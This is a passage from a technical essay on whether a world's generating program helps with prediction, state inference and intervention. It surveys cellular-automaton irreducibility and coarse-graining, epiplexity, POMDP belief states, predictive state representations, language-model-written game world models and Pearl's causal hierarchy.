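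Israeli and Goldenfeld call the definition "somewhat loose", because it isn't always clear how to compare running times on different kinds of machine. Wolfram also allowed irreducible systems some "superficial reducibility", and Israeli and Goldenfeld found no clear line between superficial and genuine reducibility. They found reducibility of this kind in rule 110 itself. After the automaton has run for a while, many sequences of cells can no longer occur, so anyone updating the cells in blocks can delete those sequences from the table of block updates. With blocks of 21 cells, only about 3 per cent of the table remains. This reduces the computation by a constant factor, but the amount of computation still grows with the number of steps.

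Irreducibility and P-completeness are therefore different properties. P-completeness is exactly defined and has been proved for rule 110, but it limits shortcuts only if P and NC are different. Irreducibility would rule out large savings for a single system without that assumption, but nobody can prove that a system is irreducible until "large" has a definition. The deliberately slow automaton is P-complete but, on any reasonable reading, reducible, because its user can skip nearly all of its steps.

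### Predicting less than everything

A user who lacks the resources to predict every cell may be content with a less detailed prediction. Weather forecasters, for example, don't track molecules. Coarse-graining replaces detailed states with summaries that drop some of the detail. It helps with prediction if the summaries follow a rule of their own.

Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for such rules systematically. They divided the line into blocks of N cells and chose a projection, P, which replaces each block with a single summary value. Then they looked for a new rule, B, that would satisfy

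P(state after N steps) = B(P(state now))

for every possible state. If B exists, summarizing first and then applying B gives the same result as running the full automaton for N steps and then summarizing. The user can throw the detail away at the start and still predict every future summary exactly.

The ring world's rule is an easy case because a coarser version of the world follows the same rule. If an observer keeps only the even-numbered cells and looks only at even-numbered times, each cell she keeps becomes the XOR of the nearest kept cells on either side. The coarse world has half as many cells and half as many steps.

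Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules. They failed on the other 16, which are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and colour reversals. They suspected that the cause was limited computing power rather than a real obstacle, since the number of possible projections rises very fast with block size. For blocks of more than four cells, they could not check every projection onto two values.

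Some of the results are useful descriptions. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic on a one-lane road, in which a car moves forward if the space ahead is empty and otherwise waits. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the road into pairs of spaces and recorded only how many cars each pair held. These counts follow their own rule, which shows stretches of empty road, free-flowing traffic and jams.

Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld marked each block of three cells as black if all three cells held 1, and white otherwise. The blocks then follow rule 128, under which a black block stays black only if both neighbouring blocks are black too. Black regions therefore shrink by one block at each end, and anyone can calculate when they will disappear without simulating the steps in between. But the coarse description leaves out smaller structures, which make up most of the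 pattern.

Coarse-graining can discard both details whose effects soon disappear and details with lasting effects. With six-cell blocks, Israeli and Goldenfeld could merge a few of rule 146's 64 block states, leaving 62, because the differences between the merged states died out after a few steps. The black-and-white description of rule 146 discards details with lasting effects. Changing one small segment of the starting row can produce differences that spread without limit, yet both histories have the same summary. A user who later needs an individual cell cannot recover it from the summary.

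Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped rule 110's cells into blocks of twelve and eliminated 1,131 of the 4,096 block states without losing anything that affects the long run. But to get a predictable description, they had to use a trivial one, which records only whether a block contains any of certain five-cell sequences that no earlier row can produce. These sequences can appear only in the starting row, so the answer is "no" at every later time.

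They concluded that computational irreducibility is a poor measure of physical complexity, because a physicist usually wants coarse information, which may be predictable when the fine detail isn't. That seems right, but the rule 110 example shows its limits. The system determines which coarse-grainings work, and the user can only choose from among them, so they don't help her if none answers her query.

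They also argued that workable coarse-grainings should become more common at larger scales. With blocks of two cells, about a third of the elementary rules had a workable coarse-graining, compared with roughly one in 16 million randomly chosen four-state automata. In their view, the behaviour of large blocks has far more structure than a random table because it still comes from a very short rule. They relied on numerical evidence because they could not prove the connection.

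### When the better predictor is the longer program

Coarse-graining usually makes the state smaller, but it can make the program larger. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, each square of a grid is alive or dead. A live square survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead square comes to life if exactly three are. That is the whole law. But people who watch the game soon start to talk about blocks that never change, oscillators that repeat, gliders that move diagonally and guns that emit gliders. Someone who can't update every square may still be able to predict when a glider will reach a certain place. To do so, she needs a catalogue of objects with their speeds and the results of their collisions, and this catalogue is much longer than the law.

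Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proposed a way to measure the length of what such an observer has to learn. Suppose that she has to send some data, X, to a friend, and pays for each bit. She first sends a program that assigns probabilities to possible data, then sends the data in a code based on those probabilities, in which an outcome with probability 1/8 costs three bits. The program must run within a time limit T. The best program, P*, minimizes the total expected cost:

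|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the program's length in bits, and the second term is the expected number of bits needed to encode the data once the friend has the program. The length of P* is the epiplexity of X, written S_T(X). The second term for P*, E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X). Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with time T can use, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to her. Usable information, as defined by Xu and colleagues, also depends on what the observer can compute, but it measures only how much her uncertainty falls, not the length of the program she needs.

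Fair coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every outcome equal probability and a longer program predicts no better. A row that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. Pseudorandom generators, which cryptographers believe exist, stretch a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from coin tosses. If the seed has k bits and the output has n bits, the output's ordinary Shannon entropy is at most k. Finzi and colleagues proved that, for a polynomial-time observer, the output's time-bounded entropy is nearly n and its epiplexity is close to constant. If we treat the generator as a world's law and the seed as its initial state, an observer who has the law but not the initial state can predict practically nothing, even though the generating program is short and quick to run.

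In the Game of Life, an observer who also has the initial state may still lack the time to run the short program. A fast observer and a slow one can both apply the rule to predict one step, so their best programs have about the same length. To predict many steps, the fast observer applies the rule repeatedly, but the slow one runs out of time and needs the catalogue. Finzi and colleagues call a system "epiplexity-emergent" if, as the system gets larger, the difference between the two observers' program lengths stays bounded for one step but grows without limit for many steps. They argue that the Game of Life should qualify, because larger boards have room for more kinds of object worth knowing about. They do not prove this, and they expect a proof to be difficult because small changes to the rule can destroy the objects.

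They trained language models to predict what a random row of 64 cells in an elementary cellular automaton would become after 48 steps, and measured what the models learned from 100 million tokens of data (tokens are the small units in which such models process text). They estimated program length from how the models' prediction error fell during training.

| Rule | What the models learned | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
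|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Nearly perfect prediction, very quickly | Low | Low |
| 30 | Almost nothing | Low | High |
| 54 | Slow, continuing improvement | High | Medium |

Rule 15 is easy to predict because each cell takes the opposite of its left-hand neighbour's value. After 48 steps the reversals cancel, and on a ring the result is the starting row moved 48 places to the right. Finzi and colleagues describe rule 30's output as intractable with limited computation, but direct simulation takes 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates, which a cheap calculator could manage. The task was intractable for these models as trained, so the experiment shows how much the difficulty depends on the observer rather than that rule 30 is hard to predict.

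A second experiment with rule 54 tests the argument about the Game of Life more directly. Finzi and colleagues compared models that predicted the final row in one go with "looped" models that could write out intermediate rows. At first, giving the one-go models more computing power improved their predictions and raised their estimated epiplexity. Above a certain amount of computing power, the looped models suddenly did better, and the estimated epiplexity of the best model dropped sharply. According to Finzi and colleagues, the one-go models had probably been learning about moving patterns and their collisions, until a looped model had enough computing power to run the short program instead.

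The result fits the argument, but it has weaknesses as evidence. The definition takes the best of all programs that run within the time limit, but the experimenters could only search among neural networks of one type. They also used lengths and errors to infer what the networks had learned. Finzi and colleagues think that such a drop is unusual and that more computing power normally reveals more structure. They suggest that simulating the basic laws of physics might be a much shorter way to model natural data, but that no physically possible observer is likely to have the computing power for it.

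Having the generating program of our universe may help us very little with prediction, and a meteorology textbook may be more useful. *Emergence and Algorithmic Information Dynamics of Systems and Observers* (Abrahão and Zenil, 2021) considers a different limit, the formal theory that an observer reasons with. It proves that the behaviour of some systems eventually goes beyond what any such theory can predict, even if the theory works for a while.

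### Predictors inside the world

An observer outside the world can take as long as she likes to predict an event, but one inside it has to finish before the event happens, using a computer made of the world's own cells. Suppose a machine inside an automaton could print, by time 1,000, the automaton's complete state at time 1,000,000. Someone outside could then run the generating program for 1,000 steps and copy the printout, saving nearly all the work. So an automaton with no large shortcuts can't contain such a machine. The machine would also need room to print a complete state that includes the machine itself.

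In this form the argument is sound, but it applies only to a machine that predicts everything in a world with no large shortcuts. A predictor can answer particular questions in advance without writing out the whole future. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, even though they and their computers are part of the solar system, because the motion of the planets has shortcuts and little of what happens on Earth disturbs it.

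An embedded predictor may be able to outrun very large regions of its world. Suppose that a computer the size of a galaxy runs a billion programs in rotation. A small machine inside it could not keep ahead of them all, but by running only one, it could finish that program before the rotation does. If the computer is idle, even a person could correctly predict that nothing will happen in it for a million years. Saying that embedded predictors can succeed only "locally" is therefore misleading without adding that a local region could be a galaxy. But such predictions rely on nothing outside interfering with the computer, and somebody has to build it to prevent that.

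The speed at which information travels also limits what an observer inside the world can predict. On the endless line with the ring world's rule, the shortcut for 2^20 steps uses the starting values of two cells, each 2^20 places away. Information travels at most one cell per step, so an observer at the cell in question who has to wait for those values gets them only when the event itself happens. The calculation is trivial, but she can do it in advance only if she already has the initial state in memory. To predict what she herself will see, she must also know which cell she is at.

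### When the world reads the prediction

Some predictions fail however fast the predictor is. Suppose a machine has to announce at eleven o'clock whether a lamp will be on at noon, and an electrician has wired the lamp to do the opposite of whatever the machine announces. More time or memory would not help, because giving either answer makes it false. This is a diagonal argument, the kind Alan Turing used to show that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will halt.

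Someone in another building who knows how the machine works can predict its announcement and therefore what the lamp will do, as long as her own prediction doesn't affect the wiring. So the same query about the same world can be easy for one observer to answer and impossible for another. A prediction can also make itself false without anyone intending it. If a traffic service announces that a road is clear, enough drivers may take it to cause a jam.

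The physicist David Wolpert gave this kind of limit a general form in 2008. His "inference device" has a setup, which includes the question it is asked, and a conclusion, which is yes or no. Both are facts about the history of the world that contains the device. The device can infer a quantity if, for each value the quantity might take, there is a setup that makes the device conclude "yes" exactly when the quantity has that value. This must hold in every possible history with that setup.

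It follows that no device can infer its own conclusion. When set up to answer "Is your conclusion no?", it would have to conclude "yes" exactly when its conclusion was "no". Wolpert also showed that two devices cannot each infer the other's conclusion if someone can set up each of them independently. Suppose we ask Alice "Will Bob say yes?" and Bob "Will Alice say no?" Alice is right only if their answers match, and Bob is right only if their answers differ, so they can't both be right. The proof doesn't depend on the laws of physics or on how much either of them can compute. It also doesn't require the conclusion to come before the event, so the limit applies to records of the past as well as forecasts.

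The theorem guarantees only that each device fails on some question. That question may be one nobody cares about, and the device could still answer every question about eclipses. The result matters more for a predictor whose forecasts people read and act on.

One reply is that such a predictor should randomize. Suppose that 1,000 drivers can choose between two roads. The first takes 10 minutes plus a minute for every 50 cars on it, and the second takes 15 minutes plus a minute for every 100 cars. If a traffic service announces that the first road is faster and everyone takes it, the journey lasts 30 minutes, when the second road would have taken 15. If everyone is sent to the second road instead, the journey lasts 25 minutes, when the first would have taken 10. But if the service tosses a fair coin for each driver, about 500 will take each road and both journeys will last about 20 minutes.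 The service can announce this in advance without giving any driver a reason to make it false.

Randomizing works here because a small change in the advice produces only a small change in the traffic, so at some point the forecast and the result agree. The lamp has no such point, because its wiring reverses whatever the machine announces, even if the machine chose the announcement by tossing a coin. The machine does better only if the lamp has to respond before the coin lands, and then the machine is right half the time. It is unclear what the one-half means in that case. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of one-half is usually expressing uncertainty about the weather, but this machine may know exactly how the lamp works and still have to randomize.

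A forecast can also cause the outcome it predicts. If a trusted analyst announces that a bank will fail, its customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If she announces that it is safe, they may leave their money there, and the bank survives. Either forecast would be accurate, so an analyst who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to prefer the one that saves the bank.

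## Can the program say what state the world is in?

Every forecast needs a state to start from. An observer who can see only three of the ring's eight cells doesn't know the ring's full state, and how much a generating program can help her infer it depends on what the program contains.

If the program contains both the initial state and a deterministic law, it fixes the complete state at every time. An observer with such a program and a working clock can work out, without looking at the ring, that every cell holds 1 at time 2, including the five she can't see. If she doesn't know the time or which cells are in front of her, she doesn't know her own position in the history, but the program still fixes the history.

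Working out the answer may still take far more work than measuring it. A doctor who had the law and the initial state of the universe could find her patient's temperature by simulating the universe from its beginning to the present, but a thermometer would take a minute. If the law involves chance, the initial state doesn't determine the later ones, so she would have to measure anyway.

A program that contains only the law doesn't specify which state the world is in. Suppose an observer reads 110 in cells 2, 3 and 4 at time 0 and wants to know what the other five cells hold. They could hold any of 32 combinations. The law connects each state to the next, but any state can come first, so the law can't help her rule out any of them until she looks again.

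### Four readings of the ring

Suppose the observer knows the law and the time, and knows that she is looking at cells 0, 1 and 2. The ring starts at 10110100, though she doesn't know this. Over four steps she reads 101, 001, 111 and 000. We write x0 to x7 for the starting values of the cells.

| Time | Reading | What it adds | Starting states left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | x0 = 1, x1 = 0, x2 = 1 | 32 |
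| 1 | 001 | x7 = 0, x3 = 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 111 | x6 = 0, x4 = 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 000 | x5 = 1 | 1 |

At time 1, cell 0 holds x7 XOR x1. She reads 0 there and knows that x1 is 0, so x7 is 0. Cell 2 holds x1 XOR x3 and reads 1, so x3 is 1. Cell 1 holds x0 XOR x2, which she could have predicted because she already knew both. At time 2, each cell holds the XOR of the starting values two places away on either side. Since she knows x0 and x2, she can work out x6 from cell 0 and x4 from cell 2, which leaves only x5 unknown. At time 3, cell 0 holds the XOR of what cells 7 and 1 held at time 2. Cell 7 held x5 XOR x1, which equals x5, and she had read 1 in cell 1. She now reads 0 in cell 0, so x5 is 1.

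Running the program turns a starting state into readings, but she needed to get from readings to a starting state. The program supplied the equations, and she solved them with a separate procedure that it doesn't contain. She could have avoided algebra by running the program from all 256 starting states and crossing out those that gave the wrong readings. But each extra cell doubles the number of runs, so a ring of 300 cells would need 2^300 of them. Solving the equations for 300 cells takes roughly 300³ steps, or 27 million. That method works because the rule is additive, and it needs accurate readings. If she sometimes misreads a cell, her equations may contradict one another, and finding the solution that assumes the fewest mistakes is very hard for XOR equations in general.

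Finding the present state can be much easier than finding the starting state. The ring world's law destroys information, so the number of possible states falls from 256 at time 0 to 64 at time 1, 16 at time 2, four at time 3 and one from time 4 onwards. The four states that remain at time 3 each repeat a single pair of values around the ring. An observer who arrives at time 3 and reads 000 therefore knows immediately that the whole ring is empty. She will never find out how it started, because 64 starting states lead to an empty ring at time 3 and they all give the same readings from then on.

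### Belief states and the Bayes filter

Crossing out states works when observations are reliable and nothing happens by chance. Otherwise an observer has to track how probable each state is. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot that navigates an office building with a map. It sometimes overshoots when it turns, and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. It might be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with a small chance that it is on the fifth.

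The robot could act as if it were in the most probable place, but it would then lose track of how uncertain it was, and a lost robot may do better to stop and read a sign. Kaelbling and colleagues have it keep a belief state instead, which is a probability distribution over states given all observations so far. They work with partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. A POMDP specifies four things besides its lists of states, actions and observations:

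- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a takes the world from state s to state s′;
- O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o on reaching s′ by action a;
- R(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s;
- a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

After each action and observation, the robot replaces its old belief b with a new one, b′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

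This update is the Bayes filter. The sum applies the law to the old belief, O weights each resulting state by how well it fits the new observation, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In Kaelbling and colleagues' example, a robot is in a corridor of four squares numbered from west to east. Square 3 is the goal, and the others look identical. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the robot the opposite way, but the robot stays where it is if a wall blocks it. At first it is equally likely to be in square 1, 2 or 4. It then tries to go east. Summing over the squares it could have started from gives probabilities of about 0.067 for square 1, 0.3 for square 2, 0.333 for the goal and 0.3 for square 4. The robot doesn't see the goal, which rules out square 3, so it divides the other probabilities by their total, 0.667, and gets 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. If it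 tries to go east again and still doesn't see the goal, the probability of square 4 rises to 0.736.

The observer of the ring was using the same filter. If she starts by giving all 256 states equal probability, her four readings narrow them to 32 equally likely states, then eight, then two, then one. The law doesn't supply the starting probabilities or specify which cells she can see, so she has to add both before she can use it to estimate the state.

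### Why a belief state is enough

A belief state usually takes much less space than the full record of what an observer has done and seen, but it loses nothing that she could use. In a POMDP the future depends on the past only through the present state. The probability of any future observation is therefore an average over states:

Pr(future | past) = Σₛ b(s) Pr(future | s)

The past appears on the right-hand side only in b(s). If two robots reach the same belief by different routes, they should expect the same observations and rewards from any plan, so the best plan for one is also the best plan for the other. Statisticians call a summary of the past like this belief a sufficient statistic. Sawaki and Ichikawa (1978) credit the mathematician Dynkin with showing that the state probabilities are sufficient for the whole past. In *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information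 I* (1965), the control theorist Karl Johan Åström studied a similar model with finitely many states and actions. According to Sawaki and Ichikawa, his method for finding nearly optimal plans applied only to problems in two dimensions.

*The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* shows that, when a finite number of decisions remain, the best achievable expected payoff is a convex, piecewise-linear function of the state probabilities. Each fixed plan has an expected payoff in each state. Its overall expected payoff is the average of these, weighted by the state probabilities, which plots as a straight line. The agent chooses the best plan for its belief, so its payoff follows the highest of these lines at each point, which forms a convex curve. Because the curve is convex, a free, truthful hint about the state never lowers the payoff the agent can expect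 on average.

### Running forwards and inferring backwards

The filter's formula is short, but using it can take a great deal of computation. A belief about a ring of n cells may need 2^n probabilities, which is too many to list when n is 400. Rodriguez, Parr and Koller say that methods that rely on a full belief state suit only small problems because computing or representing one is intractable. They also report that, in many settings, an agent can maintain an approximate belief that stays fairly close to the true one.

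The possible states can sometimes be described compactly. After one reading of a 300-cell ring, 2^297 starting states remain, but three equations describe them all. For other worlds, changing the form of the description does not remove the difficulty. Even given the law of a finite two-dimensional automaton and its complete present state, deciding whether any state could have come before the present one is NP-complete. This means that a proposed answer is easy to check, and that a fast general method would give a fast method for every problem with easily checked answers.

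We can see why with an automaton that checks electrical circuits. Each cell of the grid holds a bit and a component, such as a wire or an AND gate. At every step the component stays the same, and the new bit is 1 if the old bits nearby fit that component and 0 otherwise. The bits fit an AND gate if the gate's bit was the AND of the bits on its two input wires. Any bit fits an input cell, and the output cell's old bit must also have been 1. Running this automaton forwards one step takes one quick check per cell. But a predecessor of a grid on which every bit is 1 must have the same components, and its bits must be signals that make the circuit output 1. A method that always found predecessors quickly would therefore also quickly find inputs that make any circuit output 1, and that problem is NP-complete.

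Evaluating a circuit on given inputs takes only as many steps as it has gates, but finding k inputs that produce a given output may require searching through 2^k combinations. Going forward, each cell in a grid has exactly one next value, which depends on only a few neighbours. Several combinations of neighbours could have produced that value, so going backward requires choosing among them, and a choice that works in one corner of the grid may be ruled out by something in another. A one-dimensional row is easier to take back a single step, because someone working along it only has to track which values are possible for the last two cells.

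Chance doesn't make inference easier in general. A Bayesian network is a diagram that gives the probabilities of each variable in terms of the variables that directly affect it. To simulate one, a user first draws random values for the variables that nothing else affects, then works through the rest in order. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in such networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. A network can represent a circuit whose inputs are coin tosses, and the probability that the circuit outputs 1 is above zero only if some set of inputs makes it output 1.

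Planning is harder still. In 1987 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed that finding a good plan over a limited number of steps takes polynomial time if the agent can always see the state, but is PSPACE-complete under partial observation. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and researchers generally believe that some of these problems are much harder than any in NP. Planning under partial observation is hard partly because a plan must specify what to do after each possible sequence of observations. With two possible observations at each step, there are over a million possible sequences after twenty steps.

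These are worst-case results, and some cases, such as the ring world, are easy. Pseudorandom generators, with the seed as the initial state, are hard cases. A long output may be consistent with only one seed, but no polynomial-time method can reliably recover that seed, because such a method could also tell the output from coin tosses, which pseudorandomness rules out.

### Could a state be nothing more than predictions?

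Belief states assume that the observer has a list of possible states. Someone who has only seen readings may wonder what those hidden states add. Littman, Sutton and Singh proposed in *Predictive Representations of State* (2001) to represent the state by predictions alone. They define a test as a sequence of actions and observations, such as "push the door, see it open, walk in, see a light". A test's prediction is the probability of getting its observations if one takes its actions. They argue that if we knew the outcome of every possible test, we would know everything about the system.

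There are infinitely many tests, but a few predictions can determine all the others. Suppose a POMDP has n states. For each test t we can write down n numbers, u_t(s), the probability that the test succeeds from each state. The prediction for t is then

P(t | past) = Σₛ b(s) u_t(s)

At most n of these lists of numbers can be linearly independent, and every other list is a weighted sum of those. The prediction for any other test is then the same weighted sum of the predictions for the chosen tests. So a linear representation never needs more tests than the smallest POMDP has states. Littman and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for finding the tests from a POMDP.

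Their example has five positions in a row. The action "float" moves the system one place left or right at random, and "reset" sends it to the right-hand end. The observation is always 0, except that a reset gives 1 if the system was already at that end. Immediately after a reset, another reset is certain to give 1. After one or two floats the probability is 0.5, after three or four it is 0.375, and it keeps falling towards 0.2. No record of fixed length is enough to predict this exactly, because the last reset may have happened before the record begins. But two predictions are enough: the chance of seeing 1 after "reset", and the chance of seeing 0 and then 1 after "float, reset". These are always neighbouring values in the sequence of probabilities, and together they identify how many floats have followed the last reset. A linear representation needs five such predictions.

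*A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains* (2023) describes predictive representations as more general than POMDPs. They are a good account of state for an observer who wants only to predict her own observations, but whether they are a complete account depends on what else she wants to know. In the ring world, an observer who sees only cell 0 can get 16 different sequences of readings at times 0 to 3, and after that she always reads 0, so the 256 starting states reduce to 16 predictive ones. On the usual history she reads 1, 0, 1, 0. Both values of cell 3 at time 0 are consistent with these readings, and no test available to her could decide between them, so even her complete predictive state can't tell her which value was correct.

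Such a distinction may also matter to what she does. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) describes a robot that earns one reward for picking up a load at one end of a five-cell corridor and another for delivering it at the other. The robot can observe whether it is at the loading end, the unloading end or in between, but not whether it is carrying a load. The world has ten states, because the robot can be loaded or unloaded in each of the five cells. Since the load never affects what the robot will observe, five tests are enough to predict every observation, and the predictive state for a given cell is the same whether the robot is loaded or not. A belief state distinguishes the two cases, because the robot can work out whether it is loaded from where it has been.

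The reward depends on the load, so the merged states cannot represent it. The best linear approximation assigns a reward of 0.5 at either end, whether or not the robot is loaded. A robot that maximizes this approximate reward goes to one end and stays there. Over 1,000 runs of 100 steps, its true return averaged 0.6, compared with 4.5 for the optimal plan and 1.2 for moving at random.

Baisero and Amato found that predictive states couldn't represent the rewards exactly in eight of 63 test problems, 60 of which came from a standard collection. The errors in the rewards for those eight were large. They could compute long-run plans for six of the eight. In five of those six, planning from predictive states gave worse results than the optimal plan, although it did worse than chance only on the loading robot problem.

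Baisero and Amato add expected rewards to the predictions, so the answers give both how likely a test is to succeed and what reward a further action would bring. They prefer this to treating the reward as another observation, because rewards are often available while a system is learning but not when it is in use, and because an agent that could see its rewards might use them to infer the hidden state, which changes the problem. With expected rewards added, the representation matched every reward in the original problems, and plans made with it achieved the same returns as the optimal ones to within sampling error. It still needs no hidden states. Littman and colleagues had explicitly limited their proposal to predicting a system, not controlling it, so this result extends the proposal more than it refutes it. A state can be a set of answers, but the answers must cover everything the agent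 cares about, and predictions of its future observations may not be enough.

### When a language model writes the rules

Experiments with card games have separated simulating a world from inferring its state. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro a game's rules in English and records of five games. The model had to write a Python program that lists the legal moves, works out the result of each move, and reports what each player sees and scores. The researchers tested the program against the recorded games and returned any errors to the model until the program passed every test or the model ran out of attempts. A standard search algorithm then used the program to choose moves.

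This was enough for games such as chess, where both players see everything. In poker, a player who wants to look ahead must first consider what cards her opponent might hold, and the rules program doesn't work this out. So Lehrach and colleagues had the language model write a second piece of code, an inference function, which takes everything a player has seen and done and produces a possible history of the game, including the hidden deals. To check it, they ran this history through the rules program and compared the result with what the player had actually seen. Passing the check shows that the history was possible, but the function may still produce some histories too often and others too rarely. They accepted this limitation because exact inference takes exponential time in the worst case.

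The table gives the share of tests passed on new games when the training records included the hidden cards. The researchers invented Quadranto and Hand of war so that these games could not have been in the text the language model was trained on.

| Game | Rules program | Inference function |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 98% | 100% |
| Leduc poker | 99.8% | 100% |
| Quadranto | 100% | 99% |
| Hand of war | 98% | 94% |
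| Gin rummy | 75% | 54% |

Lehrach and colleagues suggest that inferring the hidden history is harder than learning the rules from fully visible games. The evidence for that ranking is weak, because inference scored higher in two of the five games and the two sets of scores count different kinds of test. In gin rummy, where the gap is widest, the rules program was itself faulty, and it may have caused some of the inference failures because the inference check runs through it. (Their text puts its accuracy at 79 per cent, slightly above the figure in their table.) The system's design is better evidence that the tasks are separate. Even a perfect rules program could not give the search algorithm the possible hidden states, so another program had to be supplied to do that. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) also separates the tasks, requiring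 five functions for the rules of every game and a sixth that samples histories for games with hidden information. *WorldFoundry* (Tian, Hou and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists state inference and forward simulation as different operations in its definition of a world model.

In a harder version, the training records contained only what one player had seen and done. The researchers could not check the hidden parts of the rules program, so they checked only that the inferred histories reproduced the player's observations. On new games, the inference functions passed 97 per cent of tests in Leduc poker, 95 per cent in Quadranto, 67 per cent in Bargaining and 10 per cent in gin rummy. The resulting players still beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly, including in gin rummy, though Gemini was a very weak opponent there. In Hand of war, the player did better than when the hidden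 cards had been available for training. Lehrach and colleagues speculate that this was because the language model was free to invent a simpler hidden state than the real one.

If they are right, a state less faithful to the world can be more useful for acting in it. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, writes that an exact belief state is sufficient for both prediction and control, provided the agent also knows how the world changes, what it will observe and what earns a reward. A state sufficient for predicting observations may be insufficient for control, as happened with the loading robot. Kim reports no experiments on these points and presents them as consequences of established theory.

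Conversely, a state can support good decisions without supporting good predictions of what the agent will see. Kim's example is MuZero, a game-playing system that learns its internal states from rewards and the quality of its moves, without having to reconstruct its observations. A state good enough for choosing the next move in a video game might leave out all the scenery needed to redraw the screen.

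## Can the program say what an intervention would do?

An observer who has inferred the state of the world can predict what will happen if nobody interferes, but she may also want to know what would happen if she changed something. She can find out by making the change inside the generating program and running it from there. This is easy in the ring world. At time 1 the ring is 00110011. Setting cell 3 to 0 makes it 00100011, and applying the rule once gives 11010111 at time 2. Without the change, every cell would have held 1 at time 2, so the change affected only cells 2 and 4.

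The observer used eight XORs and one extra instruction, and she also assumed that the rule would still apply in a state that the world can start in but never reach by itself. No undisturbed history could have shown her that it would. After any step of the rule, the even-numbered cells contain an even number of 1s, because each odd-numbered cell has contributed its value to exactly two of them. The same is true of the odd-numbered cells. Changing one cell breaks this pattern, so none of the 256 starting states leads to 00100011 at time 1 or later.

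### Structural causal models

Researchers in causal inference state such assumptions in a structural causal model, which lists the mechanisms that set each variable. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it as four things:

- U, a set of background variables, whose values come from outside the model;
- V, the variables that the model explains;
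- F, a set of functions, one for each variable in V;
- P(U), a probability distribution over the background variables.

Each function gives its variable a value based on some of the other variables, called its parents, and some of the background variables:

vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ)

The arrow shows that the right-hand side sets the left-hand side and not the reverse. The ring world fits this form if we use a separate variable for each cell at each time. The parents of cell i at time t + 1 are cells i − 1 and i + 1 at time t, and its function is XOR. The eight starting cells are the background variables. A program that contains only the law does not specify P(U), while one that also contains the initial state gives that state probability 1.

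An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. Setting X to x can give a very different answer from observing that X equals x. Suppose that air pressure is low on three days in ten and that a barometer always shows it correctly. A storm follows on 80 per cent of low-pressure days and 10 per cent of other days. The probability of a storm is 0.8 for someone who sees a low reading, but only 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31 for someone who pushes the needle down, the same as on any day, because the barometer isn't a parent of the storm.

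Pearl's hierarchy has three levels of question:

- Observation, P(y | x): the barometer reads low, so how likely is a storm?
- Intervention, P(y | do(x)): if someone pushes the needle down, how likely is a storm?
- Counterfactual, P(yₓ | x′, y′): the barometer read low and a storm came, so would it have come if someone had jammed the needle at "high"?

A user can answer all three with a complete structural causal model, but for a counterfactual they must also infer the day's background conditions from what happened. This step is called abduction.

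### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

People usually have data about a world but not its mechanisms. Bareinboim and colleagues proved in their Causal Hierarchy Theorem that, for almost all structural causal models, the answers at one level of the hierarchy do not determine the answers at the next. "Almost all" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a model picked at random from a continuous range of possibilities has zero probability of being an exception.

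For example, suppose two lamps in a window are both on for half of all evenings and both off for the other half. The left lamp may come on at random and the right one copy it, or it may be the other way round. A passer-by can't tell which by watching, however long she watches. But if she goes in and keeps the left lamp off, the right one will never come on under the first wiring, and will still come on half the time under the second.

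Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, gave a version of the theorem that doesn't use a measure. They showed that the exceptions form a "meagre" set, which is small in a topological sense, even among models that share a known order of the variables in time. No amount of data could therefore statistically verify that a world belongs to this set. So scientists can't statistically verify any assumption strong enough to let them infer counterfactual probabilities from experiments in general.

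The theorem affects the criterion for modelling because extra resources don't remove the limit it describes. Bareinboim and colleagues contrast Pearl's hierarchy with the hierarchies of complexity theory, in which more time or memory lets a machine solve more problems. In Pearl's hierarchy, someone whose data or language covers only one level can't reach the next, however much time, memory or data they have. But Bareinboim and colleagues add that a scientist who has found the mechanisms themselves, as may be possible in Newtonian physics or molecular biology, can compute any causal answer directly or by simulation. A program can therefore answer intervention queries if its parts correspond to the world's mechanisms, but even a program with perfect output may not have such parts.

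### The causal description gap

Emadi (2026), in *The Causal Description Gap*, measured in bits how much is missing when someone has the answers at one level and wants those at the next. Write Ans_Q(M) for the complete list of answers that a model M gives to a query class Q, and n for the number of variables. The query-class description length is

DL(Q; M) = K(Ans_Q(M) | n)

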